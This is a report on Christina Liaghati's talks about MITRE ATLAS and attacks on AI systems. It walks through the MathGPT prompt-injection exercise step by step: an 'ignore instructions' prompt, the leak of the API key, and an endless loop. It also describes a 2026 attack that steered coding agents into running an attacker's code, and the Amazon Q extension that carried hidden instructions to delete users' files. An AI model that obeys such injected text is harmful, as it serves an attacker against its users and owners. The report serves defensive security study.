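# Christina Liaghati's conference talks and interviews on AI security

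## Who Christina Liaghati is, what ATLAS is, and where she has spoken

Christina Liaghati is a systems engineer who leads MITRE ATLAS, a free public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. Her employer, MITRE, is a US not-for-profit that runs research centres for the federal government and publishes security references, including CVE, a public list of specific software vulnerabilities, and CWE, a list of general types of weakness. Between 2023 and 2025 she spoke about ATLAS at security conferences, on podcasts and in the trade press. She usually talks about "AI-enabled systems", which are systems, such as a tax portal, that have an AI model as one part.

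### From physics to AI security

Liaghati earned bachelor's and master's degrees in physics at the University of Alabama in Huntsville and a doctorate in systems engineering at George Washington University, according to MITRE (2025). She then worked for the defence contractor Raytheon. In *The Need For Diverse Perspectives In AI Security With Dr. Christina Liaghati*, an October 2023 episode of the podcast The Secure Developer, she said she had been at MITRE for seven years, so she joined in about 2016.

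None of that training was in computer security. On the podcast she said that conversations with "sponsors", the government bodies that MITRE advises, led her into the field. They wanted to use AI, and around 2017 or 2018 MITRE had begun to study more closely how AI systems break under attack.

Liaghati's first traceable post in the field was operations manager of MITRE's AI and Autonomy Innovation Center. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, an undated MITRE article evidently from 2021, lists her under that title. By 2023 she was the centre's AI strategy execution and operations manager. Some people read these titles as administrative. She told SC Media in a 2023 profile that visitors used to mistake her for the assistant of the centre's male leader and ask her to schedule meetings. By September 2024 she was running MITRE's Trustworthy and Secure AI Department, which had a staff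 of 55 according to the podcast Resilient Cyber.

She has also worked outside MITRE. She co-wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on the legal and technical side of the field, and from March 2023 she helped lead a NATO "exploratory team" on threats to AI systems. In February 2025 the publisher GovExec named her to its Federal 100, an annual list of people who have improved government services through technology. In its announcement, MITRE credits her with collaborations involving more than 150 organisations in 2024 and with helping build a laboratory for testing government AI, which opened in March 2024. The announcement is a promotional press release from her employer, but the award and the posts are matters of record.

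### How ATLAS began

ATLAS grew out of adversarial machine learning, the academic study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. For years, the field focused mainly on two kinds of attack. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In evasion, an attacker gives an unaltered model an input designed to produce a wrong result, such as patterned glasses that defeat a face-recognition camera. Prompt injection came later, with language models, and uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions.

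MITRE and Microsoft wanted to bring this material to professional network defenders, so in the autumn of 2020 they released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of attack methods. Eidson lists eleven partners, including Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, the University of Toronto and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. A second version followed in 2021 with more contributors and a new name, Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, or ATLAS. Eidson dates it to the spring, but Avendano (2023), in *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide from the AI security company HiddenLayer, dates it to June. Liaghati told Eidson that the project needed "a stronger name to foster even more community adoption", which is her earliest published comment on ATLAS found for this report.

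MITRE calls Liaghati a co-founder of ATLAS. She was less specific on The Secure Developer, where she said that one conversation with a sponsor led to the work with Microsoft and that "we" created the framework. Mikel Rodriguez, then head of machine-learning research at MITRE, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft represented the project publicly in its first year, leading the session on the matrix listed in RSA Conference's *ATT&CK® for Adversarial Machine Learning*. Liaghati therefore seems to have been one of several founders who later became the project's main speaker.

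### How the catalogue works

ATLAS has four kinds of entry: tactics, techniques, case studies and mitigations. A tactic is what an attacker wants at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of getting it. Avendano calls tactics the "why" and techniques the "how". On the ATLAS website, the tactics are column headings, arranged from left to right in the likely order of an attack, with the techniques underneath.

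In the Reconnaissance column, the attacker looks for information about the target. One technique is to search open technical databases for papers by the victim's researchers. These papers may reveal which model architecture the company builds on, and an attacker who knows that can train a stand-in model and rehearse the attack on it in private. The rehearsal belongs to a different tactic, AI Attack Staging. An attack therefore involves several columns of the table, though few attacks involve all of them.

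A case study records one such path. In Avendano's example, researchers worked out how a malware detector made by the security company Cylance reached its decisions. They then appended strings copied from harmless files to known malware, and the detector passed it as benign. Avendano calls this a "real-world case study". The product was real, but the attackers were researchers and stole nothing. In ATLAS, a real malicious attack is an *incident*, and a demonstration by researchers or by a red team (people who attack a system by agreement to find its weaknesses) is an *exercise*. A fraud that cost a foreign tax authority more than $77 million, the leading example in MITRE (2023), is an incident. The difference matters for Liaghati's talks because she bases much of her argument on attacks that have already happened.

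Mitigations are the countermeasures, and the ATLAS team published a draft list of them in 2023. IT Brew's *AI models require resilience from pesky ‘poking’ hackers* (2023) picked out two, query limits and access controls. Query limits slow down anyone who learns about a model by probing it repeatedly. Mitigations were the least finished of the four parts when Liaghati began giving talks, as she told The Secure Developer.

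### Why it looks like ATT&CK

Security staff who open ATLAS for the first time usually recognise the layout. It comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacker behaviour against ordinary computer systems, which many security teams already use to describe intrusions and check their defences. Liaghati said the parallel with ordinary cybersecurity is "honestly why we made ATLAS look like ATT&CK". She expected a familiar tool to make it easier for existing security professionals to start work on an unfamiliar problem.

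ATLAS resembles ATT&CK in more than layout. In version 2026.07 of the official data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), fourteen of the sixteen tactics link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers everything from full knowledge of a model's internals to merely using a product that contains it, and AI Attack Staging, in which the attacker trains stand-in models, poisons the target or crafts deceptive inputs. This suggests that an attack on an AI system is mostly an ordinary intrusion with AI-specific steps in the middle, though shared headings can hide differences. Under Persistence, for instance, an attacker may keep a foothold by leaving poisoned training data behind, which a security team that checks only accounts and servers will not find.

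The borrowed format also limits what the matrix can cover. Every tactic describes something an adversary is trying to do, so the matrix has no place for a model that fails without an attacker. Liaghati's wider field is AI assurance, the work of showing that an AI system is fit for its use. Webinar slides by Liaghati and Baker (2024) list security, fairness, interpretability, robustness, privacy and safety among the qualities that make up assurance. The matrix addresses security directly, but it covers the other qualities only when someone deliberately causes the failure.

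### How large it is now

MITRE last modified the matrix on 27 May 2026. Twelve of its sixteen tactics predate the RSA Conference panel of April 2023, Liaghati's first conference appearance with a surviving record. MITRE added the other four while she was speaking about ATLAS: Privilege Escalation (gaining higher permissions) and Credential Access (stealing names and passwords) in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025. All four have counterparts in ATT&CK. Lateral Movement covers an attacker's movement from one part of an organisation's AI environment to another, and its entry describes AI agents as valuable targets because they often hold more permissions than an ordinary user's account.

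The best available figures for the other parts of the catalogue are from the November 2025 version. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, counts 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies. MITRE added more techniques for AI agents in early 2026, so the number of techniques has probably risen.

The 2026 file also grades each technique for maturity. Roughly, "Feasible" means the technique could work, "Demonstrated" means researchers have shown that it works, and "Realized" means attackers have used it. Collecting a victim's public AI artefacts, such as datasets and model files, is graded "Realized", while searching the victim's conference papers for methods is graded "Feasible". Readers can use the grades to see how much of the catalogue is based on real attacks.

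### Where she has spoken

Liaghati's only known statements from before April 2023 are the remark to Eidson and a written statement in Avendano's guide of February 2023. She has mentioned speaking at conferences for women in cybersecurity, but no dated programme has been found, nor has any talk of hers from 2021 or 2022.

Liaghati appeared on ITSPmagazine's podcast *Navigating the AI Security Frontier*, which was recorded ahead of the RSA Conference in San Francisco and went online on 20 April 2023. Her panel at the conference was on 24 April, according to a press report reposted by CISO2CISO. IT Brew covered the panel, as did TechTarget in *It's time to harden AI and ML for cybersecurity*.

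Several interviews carry no date, and the clues vary in quality:

- PodM8, a podcast directory, lists The Secure Developer episode under 30 October 2023, which settles that one.
- DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance ‘exploratory teams’* refers back to a meeting in March 2023. It puts the ATLAS community at more than 80 organisations; by the end of October she was saying more than a hundred. The interview therefore probably falls between spring and early autumn.
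- The MLSecOps Podcast's *MITRE ATLAS*, aimed at people who build and secure machine-learning systems, gives her the job title she held in 2023.
- A short interview with SC Media, separate from the profile, has her describing a burst of energy "just in the last year". That would suit late 2023 or 2024, and nothing firmer is available.
- The notice from DAU, the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's purchasing staff, promises "cross community data on real world AI incidents". The same phrase occurs in the abstract of her August 2024 keynote, so 2024 is the likeliest year.

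She gave that keynote at the AI Village of DEF CON, the hacker convention, from 4 to 5 p.m. on 9 August, the last slot of the first day. AI Village (2024) published the title and abstract beforehand, and the newsletter tl;dr sec later mentioned the talk in one sentence. In September she was a guest on Resilient Cyber, whose host published his questions and a summary. In November she spoke at the Australian Cyber Conference in Melbourne; the synopsis is in *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2024). The slides by Liaghati and Baker are from a December webinar, and the video is on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI Webinar* page. Her latest traceable appearance is a presentation for NIST, the US standards agency, in *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025).

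| Date | Appearance | Main audience | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2023 (listed) | ITSPmagazine podcast | Security professionals | Recording, episode notes |
| 24 April 2023 | RSA Conference panel, San Francisco | Security managers | Press reports with quotations |
| 2023, after March | DefenseScoop interview | Defence and government staff | Article with quotations |
| Probably 2023 | The MLSecOps Podcast | Machine-learning and security engineers | Episode description |
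| 2023 | SC Media profile | Security professionals | Article with quotations |
| 30 October 2023 | The Secure Developer, episode 140 | Software developers | Full transcript |
| Late 2023 or 2024 | Short SC Media interview | Security professionals | Two quotations |
| Probably 2024 | Defense Acquisition University talk | Defence purchasing staff | Advance description only |
| 9 August 2024 | DEF CON 32, AI Village keynote | Hackers and security researchers | Abstract, one-sentence outside summary |
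| 6 September 2024 | Resilient Cyber podcast | Security practitioners | Recording, host's questions and summary |
| 28 November 2024 | Australian Cyber Conference, Melbourne | Security professionals | Synopsis only |
| December 2024 | Secure AI webinar | Network defenders | Slides, video |
| 9 September 2025 | NIST presentation | Government and supply-chain security staff | Slides, short description |

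For Melbourne and the Defense Acquisition University, we have only abstracts written before the events, so we know what she planned to cover but not what she said. The Secure Developer transcript is the fullest record of her own words. We found no 2026 talks by her. Two of her colleagues, Cunningham and Dotter (2026), wrote MITRE's May 2026 post on the state of ATLAS, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.

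## The 2023 RSA Conference panel: why simple attacks on AI succeed

Liaghati spoke on the panel "Hardening AI/ML Systems: The Next Frontier of Cybersecurity" at the RSA Conference in April 2023. Bryan Vorndran, then assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division, moderated. The other speakers were Neil Serebryany, who ran the security vendor CalypsoAI, and Bob Lawton, who headed mission capabilities at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *AI Experts* (Chickowski, 2023), published on the trade site Dark Reading, quotes the speakers more fully than the other press reports, but TechTarget and IT Brew include remarks it omits.

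All the speakers thought attacks on AI were at an early stage. Lawton compared the situation with ordinary computer security in 1985 and said there was still "the time and space to get it right". Serebryany said that incidents had begun but the threat was "not full-blown yet". Liaghati explained why the attacks were still so basic.

### Her argument

Liaghati told the audience that attackers were mostly "poking" at AI systems. TechTarget, which credits the observation to both her and Serebryany, adds that attackers poke until something breaks. This works often enough that they have no reason to learn anything harder. Liaghati said attackers have plenty of room to improve, but "right now they don't have to", though she expected them to improve later.

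The reports differ on why attackers will move beyond simple attacks. TechTarget paraphrases Liaghati as saying that they will do so once organisations adopt proper AI security, while Chickowski paraphrases her as saying that their interest will grow as AI spreads into systems they can profitably attack. She may well have said both, but if better defences drive the change, an organisation that does nothing will continue to face crude attacks, whereas profit would bring more skilled attackers whether or not anyone has prepared.

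She said the danger extended beyond large technology companies. A small firm with a simple model in a financial system had as much reason to worry as an intelligence agency, and anyone deploying AI where somebody might want to misuse it should assume that "your system is vulnerable". That claim is broad, since a motive for an attack does not guarantee its success. In the 29-minute interview she gave before the conference, the high-stakes settings were finance and healthcare, according to ITSPmagazine's episode notes.

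Liaghati and Serebryany emphasized different remedies. He described AI assurance as fundamentally a machine-learning problem and wanted security staff to learn data-science measures such as precision and recall, which track a model's false alarms and misses. He also advised using the smallest model that will do the job, because it gives attackers less to exploit. Liaghati said, "It's not necessarily that complicated," and told security teams not to discount what they already knew about protecting data, applications and networks.

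The report she co-wrote, published the same month, falls somewhere between them. Musser and colleagues thought existing processes for handling software flaws were probably broad enough for many AI flaws. They also warned organisations against moving security teams onto AI without further training, and noted that fixing a flawed model, if that is possible at all, may require expensive retraining.

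### The Shanghai tax fraud

Liaghati's standard example is a fraud in Shanghai that exploited facial recognition. TechTarget also used it to illustrate the panel's point but didn't say which speaker raised it. A security team at the Chinese payments company Ant Group reported the case to ATLAS, where MITRE divides it into eight steps.

The attackers bought identity details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market and used them to register accounts in the tax system. They then bought cheap customised phones and obtained modified versions of Android, a "virtual camera" app, and software that turned a still photograph into a video with blinking eyes. When the system checked the account holder's face, the virtual camera supplied the prepared video. The system accepted it, and the attackers sent invoices to the supposed clients of a shell company.

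The recognition model received a video of the right face and presumably matched it correctly. The attackers didn't alter the model or work out how it made its decisions. The attack succeeded because the liveness check failed to confirm that a living person was in front of the camera, and because the system was wrongly assumed to be receiving video from the phone's camera.

The most detailed account is a Chinese-language report for the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏* (Lan, 2021), which quotes a suspect who specialised in beating face checks. The suspect's group usually paid 30 yuan (about $4.60) for a headshot with its identity details. An app whose name means "live photo" made the face nod, shake, blink and open its mouth. A bypass cost 25 to 300 yuan. Lan also found someone selling a phone for 1,650 yuan (about $250) that was modified to feed such videos to any app installed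 on it.

The accounts agree on the method but disagree about how much money the pair made. In the ATLAS entry, two individuals "fraudulently collect $77 million". MITRE (2023) calls the sum a loss in a fact sheet, and in Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* the pair "allegedly netted" $76.2 million. But Lan's figure, more than 500 million yuan, is the total printed on the false invoices, tax included. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* and ID Tech Wire's *Fraudsters Use Deepfake Biometrics to Hack China’s Taxation System* also give $76.2 million as the value of the invoices. A company that issues a false invoice does not normally receive the amount printed on it, so MITRE seems to have mistaken the invoice total for the amount stolen. The closest any of these accounts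 comes to a figure for the takings is the South China Morning Post's "millions of yuan", and none gives the tax lost.

The accounts also differ on whether AI made the videos. TechTarget reports that it did, and ID Tech Wire's headline uses the word "deepfake". Lan and the South China Morning Post mention only an app, which Vumetric's *Pair accused of turning photos into vids* (2021) describes as "widely available". The app may have used machine learning, but no account explains how it worked. Liaghati's argument largely holds either way, because the attackers needed no knowledge of AI to use the app.

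The current ATLAS entry may combine a general account of the technique with one prosecution of criminals who used something very similar, although the sources' descriptions fit together well. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of the catalogue's early case studies, mentions the phones, the virtual camera and the animated photographs, but no tax office, sum of money or source. MITRE's file dates the entry to December 2020, months before the press reports, so someone added the fraud to it later. Lan places the face check on an unnamed government platform where the group registered shell companies, and never says that the platform belonged to the tax authority. The English-language reports do, perhaps based on a prosecutors' notice that the South China Morning Post also cites.

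The attack was simple in the sense that matters for Liaghati's argument, because it was cheap and took no machine-learning skill. But the operation involved specialised roles and modified phones, so "poking" is a poor word for it, and Biometric Update called the attack "sophisticated".

### Whether most attacks are simple

The Shanghai case is good evidence that a simple attack can succeed, but it does not show that most attacks are simple. In a report co-written with Liaghati, Musser and colleagues explain why the known cases may mislead. Most information about AI vulnerabilities comes from academics, security companies and in-house red teams. Detecting some attacks takes data-science skills that many security teams lack, and organisations that do notice an attack rarely tell anyone. According to the early case-study page that Hack Liberty preserves, AI systems in everyday use also had "little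 to no logging and alerting".

Under those conditions, crude attacks would dominate the record regardless of which attacks were most common. According to Lan, the false-invoice case exposed the Shanghai face-check scheme, which the pair had been running since 2018. An attack that left no paper trail might never have been discovered.

Other incidents in ATLAS from before the panel also fit her description. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, partly by telling it to "repeat after me". From October 2020 a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and collected at least $3.4 million. He got past the identity service ID.me with forged driving licences, wearing the same wig in the licence photograph and the selfie. In December 2022 someone slipped malware into preview versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, by giving a malicious package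 the name of a genuine component. But these are a handful of cases over nearly seven years, and all of them were noticed and reported, so nobody can estimate from them what share of attacks is crude.

Her claim about motive has some support from outside ATLAS. Lan describes researchers at RealAI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, who used a single photograph to design special glasses and beat the face locks of 19 phones in 15 minutes. So it was possible to attack the recognition model itself in 2021, but the criminals in the same article were still animating headshots. Zhang Xudong, a product manager at RealAI, told Lan that attackers at the time mainly targeted liveness checks. The weaknesses were also common. Six months after the panel, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2023) announced that its researchers had found security flaws in 11 of 18 software kits for mobile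 facial recognition.

This reasoning applies best to thieves, who want money for the least effort. It applies less well to a foreign intelligence service, which may want to stay in a system for years and so have reason to be subtle even where crude methods would work. Musser and colleagues expected attacks from both groups.

The prediction that attackers will improve is hard to test because the press reports give no date or measure for it. If attacks stay crude, Liaghati can answer that defences have not improved enough. Better monitoring would also reveal subtle attacks that were already happening, which would look in the records like an increase in sophistication. The incidents added to ATLAS since 2023 can therefore test the prediction only partly.

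Red teams can find weaknesses that no victim has reported, and red teaming came up repeatedly in Liaghati's interviews that year. ITSPmagazine's notes mention the importance of paying for it in critical systems. On The MLSecOps Podcast, she discussed it along with new kinds of attack on language models and ways to fit security into the routine work of building and running models. She also recorded *Exploring AI/ML Security Risks* (2023) for the podcast at the Black Hat security conference in August. Staff of Protect AI, the security company behind the podcast, asked her and three other guests what the largest threat to AI was and what the field should concentrate on, but the written notes don't include the answers. No transcript of any of the three interviews has surfaced, and the notes don't show whether she thought subtle attacks were going unnoticed.

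### Publishing less about one's models

Liaghati's most specific advice at the panel was that organisations could reduce the danger by thinking about how much they reveal publicly, including which models and data they use, where the data comes from, and what the larger system around the AI looks like.

Several exercises in ATLAS support her point. The researchers who bypassed the Cylance malware detector began with the company's public talks and patent filings. A group at Berkeley used published papers to identify the datasets and model designs behind commercial translation services. The group then trained an imitation model on the services' output, and inputs that caused errors in the imitation also caused errors in Google's and Systran's systems.

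Besides published documents, such attackers used information that the products themselves revealed. Cylance's product had a detailed logging mode that exposed how it scored files. Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers, where researchers could collect them and train a copy of the filter. Companies that follow Liaghati's advice would have to check what their products reveal as well as what their staff publish.

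Secrecy can slow an attacker down, but it doesn't fix the weakness. The advice would probably have done nothing in Shanghai, where the fraudsters bought photographs of people and needed to know little more about the system than any user could see, which was that it asked for a moving face. ID.me could hardly have kept its procedure secret either, because customers have to follow it. Zhang also told Lan that the facial-recognition industry relied on a few very similar methods. If so, a company gains little by hiding which one it uses.

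Musser and colleagues seem at first to recommend the opposite. Their report came out of a workshop that research centres at Georgetown and Stanford convened in July 2022, and it recommends, among other things, that developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems "must prioritize transparency". By high-risk they mean systems that influence decisions about housing, credit, employment, healthcare and the like. At a minimum, people should generally know when such a system is being used on them. Many participants also wanted designers to disclose important trade-offs, such as the one between security and fairness, partly so that people could seek redress for harmful decisions. They disagreed about how much further to go, and many stressed that transparency should not mean publishing every vulnerability.

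The two recommendations mostly concern different information. A bank can tell a loan applicant that a model assessed the application without naming the model or describing the system around it. The recommendations can conflict over training data. Liaghati lists its origin among the things to be careful about, but an applicant who suspects discrimination may need to know it. Disclosing a trade-off could also help an attacker if it reveals that the designers gave up some robustness for accuracy. The report has no rule for such cases.

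Liaghati is quoted asking organisations to think about how much they publish, which leaves room for some disclosure. TechTarget's paraphrase, "Not revealing what you're doing", is stricter than anything she is quoted as saying. The transparency recommendation may not be her own view, since the report states that not every author endorses every recommendation.

Both Liaghati and the report recommended that organisations share more information about attacks. At the panel, she called on them to "share our ground truth on the data". Musser and colleagues proposed trusted arrangements for exchanging such reports under protection, which organisations could do while keeping model details out of public view. Several workshop participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges, but no network existed for this purpose.

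## Interviews with developers and the trade press: building security in from the start

At the RSA Conference, Liaghati told security teams that their existing skills still counted. Six months later, she had a harder message for software developers on The Secure Developer, a podcast sponsored by Snyk, which sells security tools to developers. The host, Simon Maple, then Snyk's field chief technology officer, asked how a business eager to use AI could do so responsibly. She answered that security work has to begin when a team designs the system, because with AI "You can't just patch these bugs".

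### The claim about patching

A flaw in ordinary code usually sits in particular lines, so developers can patch it without changing the rest of the software. An AI model's behaviour comes from training and depends on a huge number of learned values, so there may be no single faulty part to replace. Liaghati said that many models are "fundamentally vulnerable", or vulnerable in the context where people use them. A team that wants to keep using such a model with health data, for example, may have to return to the design stage and retrain it. Security staff who first see a system just before launch are therefore brought in too late.

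In the SC Media profile she said that traditional security methods "don't mitigate these risks nearly as well as people assume". This is hard to reconcile with her advice at the RSA Conference and another answer on the podcast. When Maple asked whether new kinds of attack or poor basic hygiene caused the most trouble, she chose hygiene. In many of the real attacks she knew of, the models were "performing as designed", and the weakness was in how organisations had connected them to other systems. Those connections are ordinary software, which developers routinely patch.

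The two cases she described in detail, the Shanghai tax fraud and an attack on a small web application called MathGPT, were both of this kind.

### MathGPT, step by step

MathGPT used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to answer maths questions. GPT-3 was bad at exact arithmetic but could write a short program to do the calculation. MathGPT therefore had GPT-3 turn each question into Python code, ran the code, and displayed the code with the answer.

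In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp noticed that the application seemed to run whatever GPT-3 wrote. In ATLAS, MITRE records the prompts that Stumpp then tried. Stumpp told the model to ignore its instructions and print "Hello World", and it did. Stumpp then asked for code that would display the server's environment variables, the settings a computer passes to its programs. They included the secret key that the application used to access GPT-3 at its owner's expense. Finally, Stumpp told the model to "compute forever". GPT-3 wrote an endless loop, the application ran it, and the site hung until the server restarted.

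ATLAS classes the case as an exercise because Stumpp reported the flaws and stole nothing. Liaghati's account on the podcast matches the case study, except that she said the attack brought the system down for "a couple of days", while the case study mentions a restart but gives no duration.

An ordinary software control would have stopped each step:

| Step | Why it worked | Control that would have stopped it |
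|---|---|---|
| Running the user's own code | The application passed GPT-3's output straight to Python | A calculator that accepts only mathematical expressions |
| Reading the secret key | The code ran where the key was stored | A sandbox (an isolated environment) with no secrets in it |
| Spending the owner's money, which Stumpp could have done but did not | A stolen key would work for anyone | A spending limit, and a new key after any leak |
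| Stalling the server | Nothing cut off a long calculation | A time limit on each calculation |

The calculator would have made MathGPT less useful, because some problems need a real program. A sandbox doesn't have that drawback, and it is a standard precaution. According to Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, ChatGPT's data-analysis tool runs code inside isolated containers.

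None of these controls changes GPT-3, which MathGPT's developers could not have retrained because they only rented access to it. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, assigns the flaw to the deployment stage of the life cycle. The flaw's discoverer evidently agreed, and blamed applications that execute a model's output directly in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison republished on his site (Willison (2023)).

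The developers responded by blocking certain prompts and replacing the key. A week after the podcast, MITRE (2023) announced new ATLAS material on generative AI and listed the MathGPT flaws as "mitigated after disclosure". Replacing the key fixed the leak, but the prompt filter was probably weak. NVIDIA examined a software library that, like MathGPT, ran model-written code, but tried to screen out dangerous operations first. NVIDIA's testers got round the screening by calling functions that the approved libraries had imported. An attacker can keep rephrasing a request, so limiting what the code can reach is safer than trying to recognise bad code.

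The same fault turned up in much more widely used software. The security researcher who publishes as rharang lists it, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, in the maths component of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. The entry covers versions before 0.0.141, so a software update evidently fixed the fault. In a later study in ATLAS, researchers found 20 flaws in 11 such toolkits that let an attacker run code. Developers can fix flaws like these one at a time, as they would in any other program.

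### Where her claim holds

Liaghati's claim is much stronger for the model itself. GPT-3 followed a stranger's instructions over those of its developers, and newer models can still be tricked in this way. In 2026 the AI Now Institute built an attack on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running on models that included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The victim only has to ask the agent to check an outside library's code. The attacker's hidden instructions then lead the agent to run the attacker's code.

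Prompt injection still works on the many models companies have trained since GPT-3. Liaghati was therefore right that nobody can simply patch it, but retraining has not fixed it either. ATLAS now lists further training as one countermeasure among several and recommends combining it with filters and checks outside the model. The entry also warns that fine-tuning (additional training for a specific purpose) can remove safe behaviour that a model learned earlier.

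Retraining makes more sense when the problem is something the model has learned, such as poisoned examples or patients' private details. Liaghati may have meant this when she mentioned health data, but she did not explain the example.

Liaghati's advice to involve security staff early also applies when no retraining is involved. The worst mistake in MathGPT was the design decision to run code written by the model in the same place as the secret key. A security engineer who saw the plan would probably have objected, and changing it then would have been easy.

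### Diverse perspectives

Liaghati's other remedy was to bring "diverse perspectives" into a project from the start. She meant, in part, a mix of professions. She said AI developers will never all learn to spot social bias in a data set or foresee how people will behave when they use a system, so she wanted psychologists and human-centred designers to work alongside them. These specialists can find risks that do not look like software faults. For example, a psychologist might predict that hospital staff will stop checking a model that is usually right.

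She also wanted more women, minorities and marginalised communities to take part in designing AI systems and deciding how to use them. She said the AI field was not very diverse and its overlap with cybersecurity was even less so. She was less specific about which risks these groups would find, though people whom a system serves badly will probably notice its failures sooner than others.

She gave little evidence that mixed teams help. She said they had been "very helpful for some groups", but she named no organisation and no risk that such a team had caught. MathGPT does not support her argument, because finding its flaws took someone who understood software security. The argument is stronger for AI assurance as a whole. A system can pass a security review and still treat one group of applicants unfairly, because no attacker is involved.

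The SC Media profile, part of a 2023 series on women in IT security, focuses on careers. Liaghati said she makes a point of describing her female colleagues' responsibilities when she introduces them. She directed newcomers to the ATLAS community and to the conferences WiCyS and Shecurity. On the podcast she talked more about making AI security easier to enter, with plainer language, a beginners' page on the ATLAS website and a public Slack channel. She admitted that there was still no clear introductory course on AI risks, because the risks depend heavily on the data, setting and purpose.

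### Adoption, stakes and the time left

Liaghati told Maple that security specialists do not want companies to avoid AI. She thought that doing security work during development would lead the public and an organisation's leaders to trust the system more, and might in some cases speed up adoption. NATO had also paired the two subjects, with one exploratory team on adopting AI and another, hers, on threats. She told DefenseScoop that the two were "very closely related".

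This is plausible when a system needs approval before use. A hospital board or a defence agency may refuse until it sees evidence that the system is secure, so a team that has the evidence ready will save time. It is less convincing for an application like MathGPT, which a developer can put online without asking anyone, because each extra check delays the launch. Liaghati gave no example of a project that security work had sped up. MITRE itself acknowledges, in the ATLAS entry on human approval of AI agents' actions, that the security benefit may conflict with the expense of additional approvals.

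That entry recommends matching the amount of oversight to the consequences of the task. Small repetitive jobs may need very little, while a system with serious consequences may need approval from several people in different organisations. Liaghati made a similar distinction in 2023, reserving the full process for "consequential" uses where a failure could do serious harm, such as healthcare, transportation and critical infrastructure. She told DefenseScoop that AI was no longer "just movie recommenders and Snapchat filters".

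Ranking systems by their stakes makes sense when security staff are scarce, but the stakes can be hard to see in advance. Although MathGPT looked like a harmless maths helper, it held an API key that an attacker could use to run up charges for the app's owner. A flaw in a shared toolkit is even harder to rank, because the toolkit's maintainers do not know whether the next product built on it will recommend films or handle medical records.

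She also thought there was little time. On the podcast she described a "tiny proactive window" to secure AI before it suffered a shock like "the worm attack on the internet". She probably meant the Morris worm of 1988, which spread through a large part of the early internet. To DefenseScoop she compared the state of AI with cybersecurity 20 or 30 years earlier, when there were things the field "could have and should have been doing better".

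The comparison explains her urgency, but she did not say when this period would end or how large an attack would have to be to end it. She told Maple that attacks were already "happening today".

An incident in July 2025 shows how such a shock might happen. According to ATLAS, an outsider used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to an extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. The code directed an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the code in an official release four days later, but its security team said a syntax error kept it from running. By 25 July, eight days after the release, the company had replaced it with a patched version. The token's excessive permissions were a basic security hygiene failure of the sort Liaghati had described.

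### The testing tools she recommended

Liaghati said that developers usually relied on a red team to find weaknesses before attackers did, and that Microsoft and Google had mature red teams of their own. Companies such as Walmart and Johnson & Johnson were more likely to hire outside specialists or try free tools. She recommended Arsenal, a free tool that MITRE and Microsoft had released in March 2023. It is built on two older tools.

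The lowest layer is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a programming library originally from IBM that contains the attack methods themselves. LF AI, the foundation that took over the project in 2020, lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules on its *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page. Besides evasion and poisoning, the attacks include extraction, which copies a model, and inference, which works out private facts about the model's training data.

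Counterfit gives testers one set of commands for ART and several other attack libraries. It began as a set of scripts that Microsoft wrote to attack individual models. Microsoft turned it into a general tool for attacking many models at once, and released it after a survey in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI. The tester chooses a target model and an attack suited to the model's data. One attack, for example, works on images and tables but not on text.

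Arsenal connects Counterfit to Caldera, MITRE's platform for rehearsing attacks on computer networks. A tester can scan a network for AI services, gain access to a model and then attack it with Counterfit. In its launch announcement, MITRE (2023) said security staff could do this "without having a deep background in ML". The tool started with a few attacker profiles, and the two organisations planned to keep developing it.

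Development seems to have stopped within months. MITRE's *Arsenal* page lists no abilities newer than June 2023 and lists Ubuntu 18.04 or 20.04, both already old, as a requirement. Ecosyste.ms repository data collected in November 2024 dates the last code change to 7 August 2023. If that is right, the code had not changed for almost three months when the podcast came out, although Liaghati described the tool as being at "a fairly early development stage". Counterfit's last recorded change was on 4 October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms data from March 2025.

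Arsenal was also a poor match for the problem she had described. The text attacks on Microsoft's *Counterfit* page mostly alter words or characters so that a model misreads a passage, such as a film review. None of them is a prompt injection, so the tool would not have found the flaws in MathGPT. Most of Counterfit's attacks are the sophisticated kind that she said criminals did not yet need. Arsenal's network scans are more relevant to the basic weaknesses she was worried about.

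Microsoft soon introduced a new tool, PyRIT, because Counterfit "did not meet our needs" for generative AI, though it still had value for older kinds of model (Microsoft, 2024). PyRIT is still active. Microsoft (2025) built it into a commercial product for testing AI agents, and Rubinlake's *PyRIT* page lists new versions in July and September 2026. A developer who wants to follow Liaghati's advice on a language model today would do better to start with PyRIT than with Counterfit.

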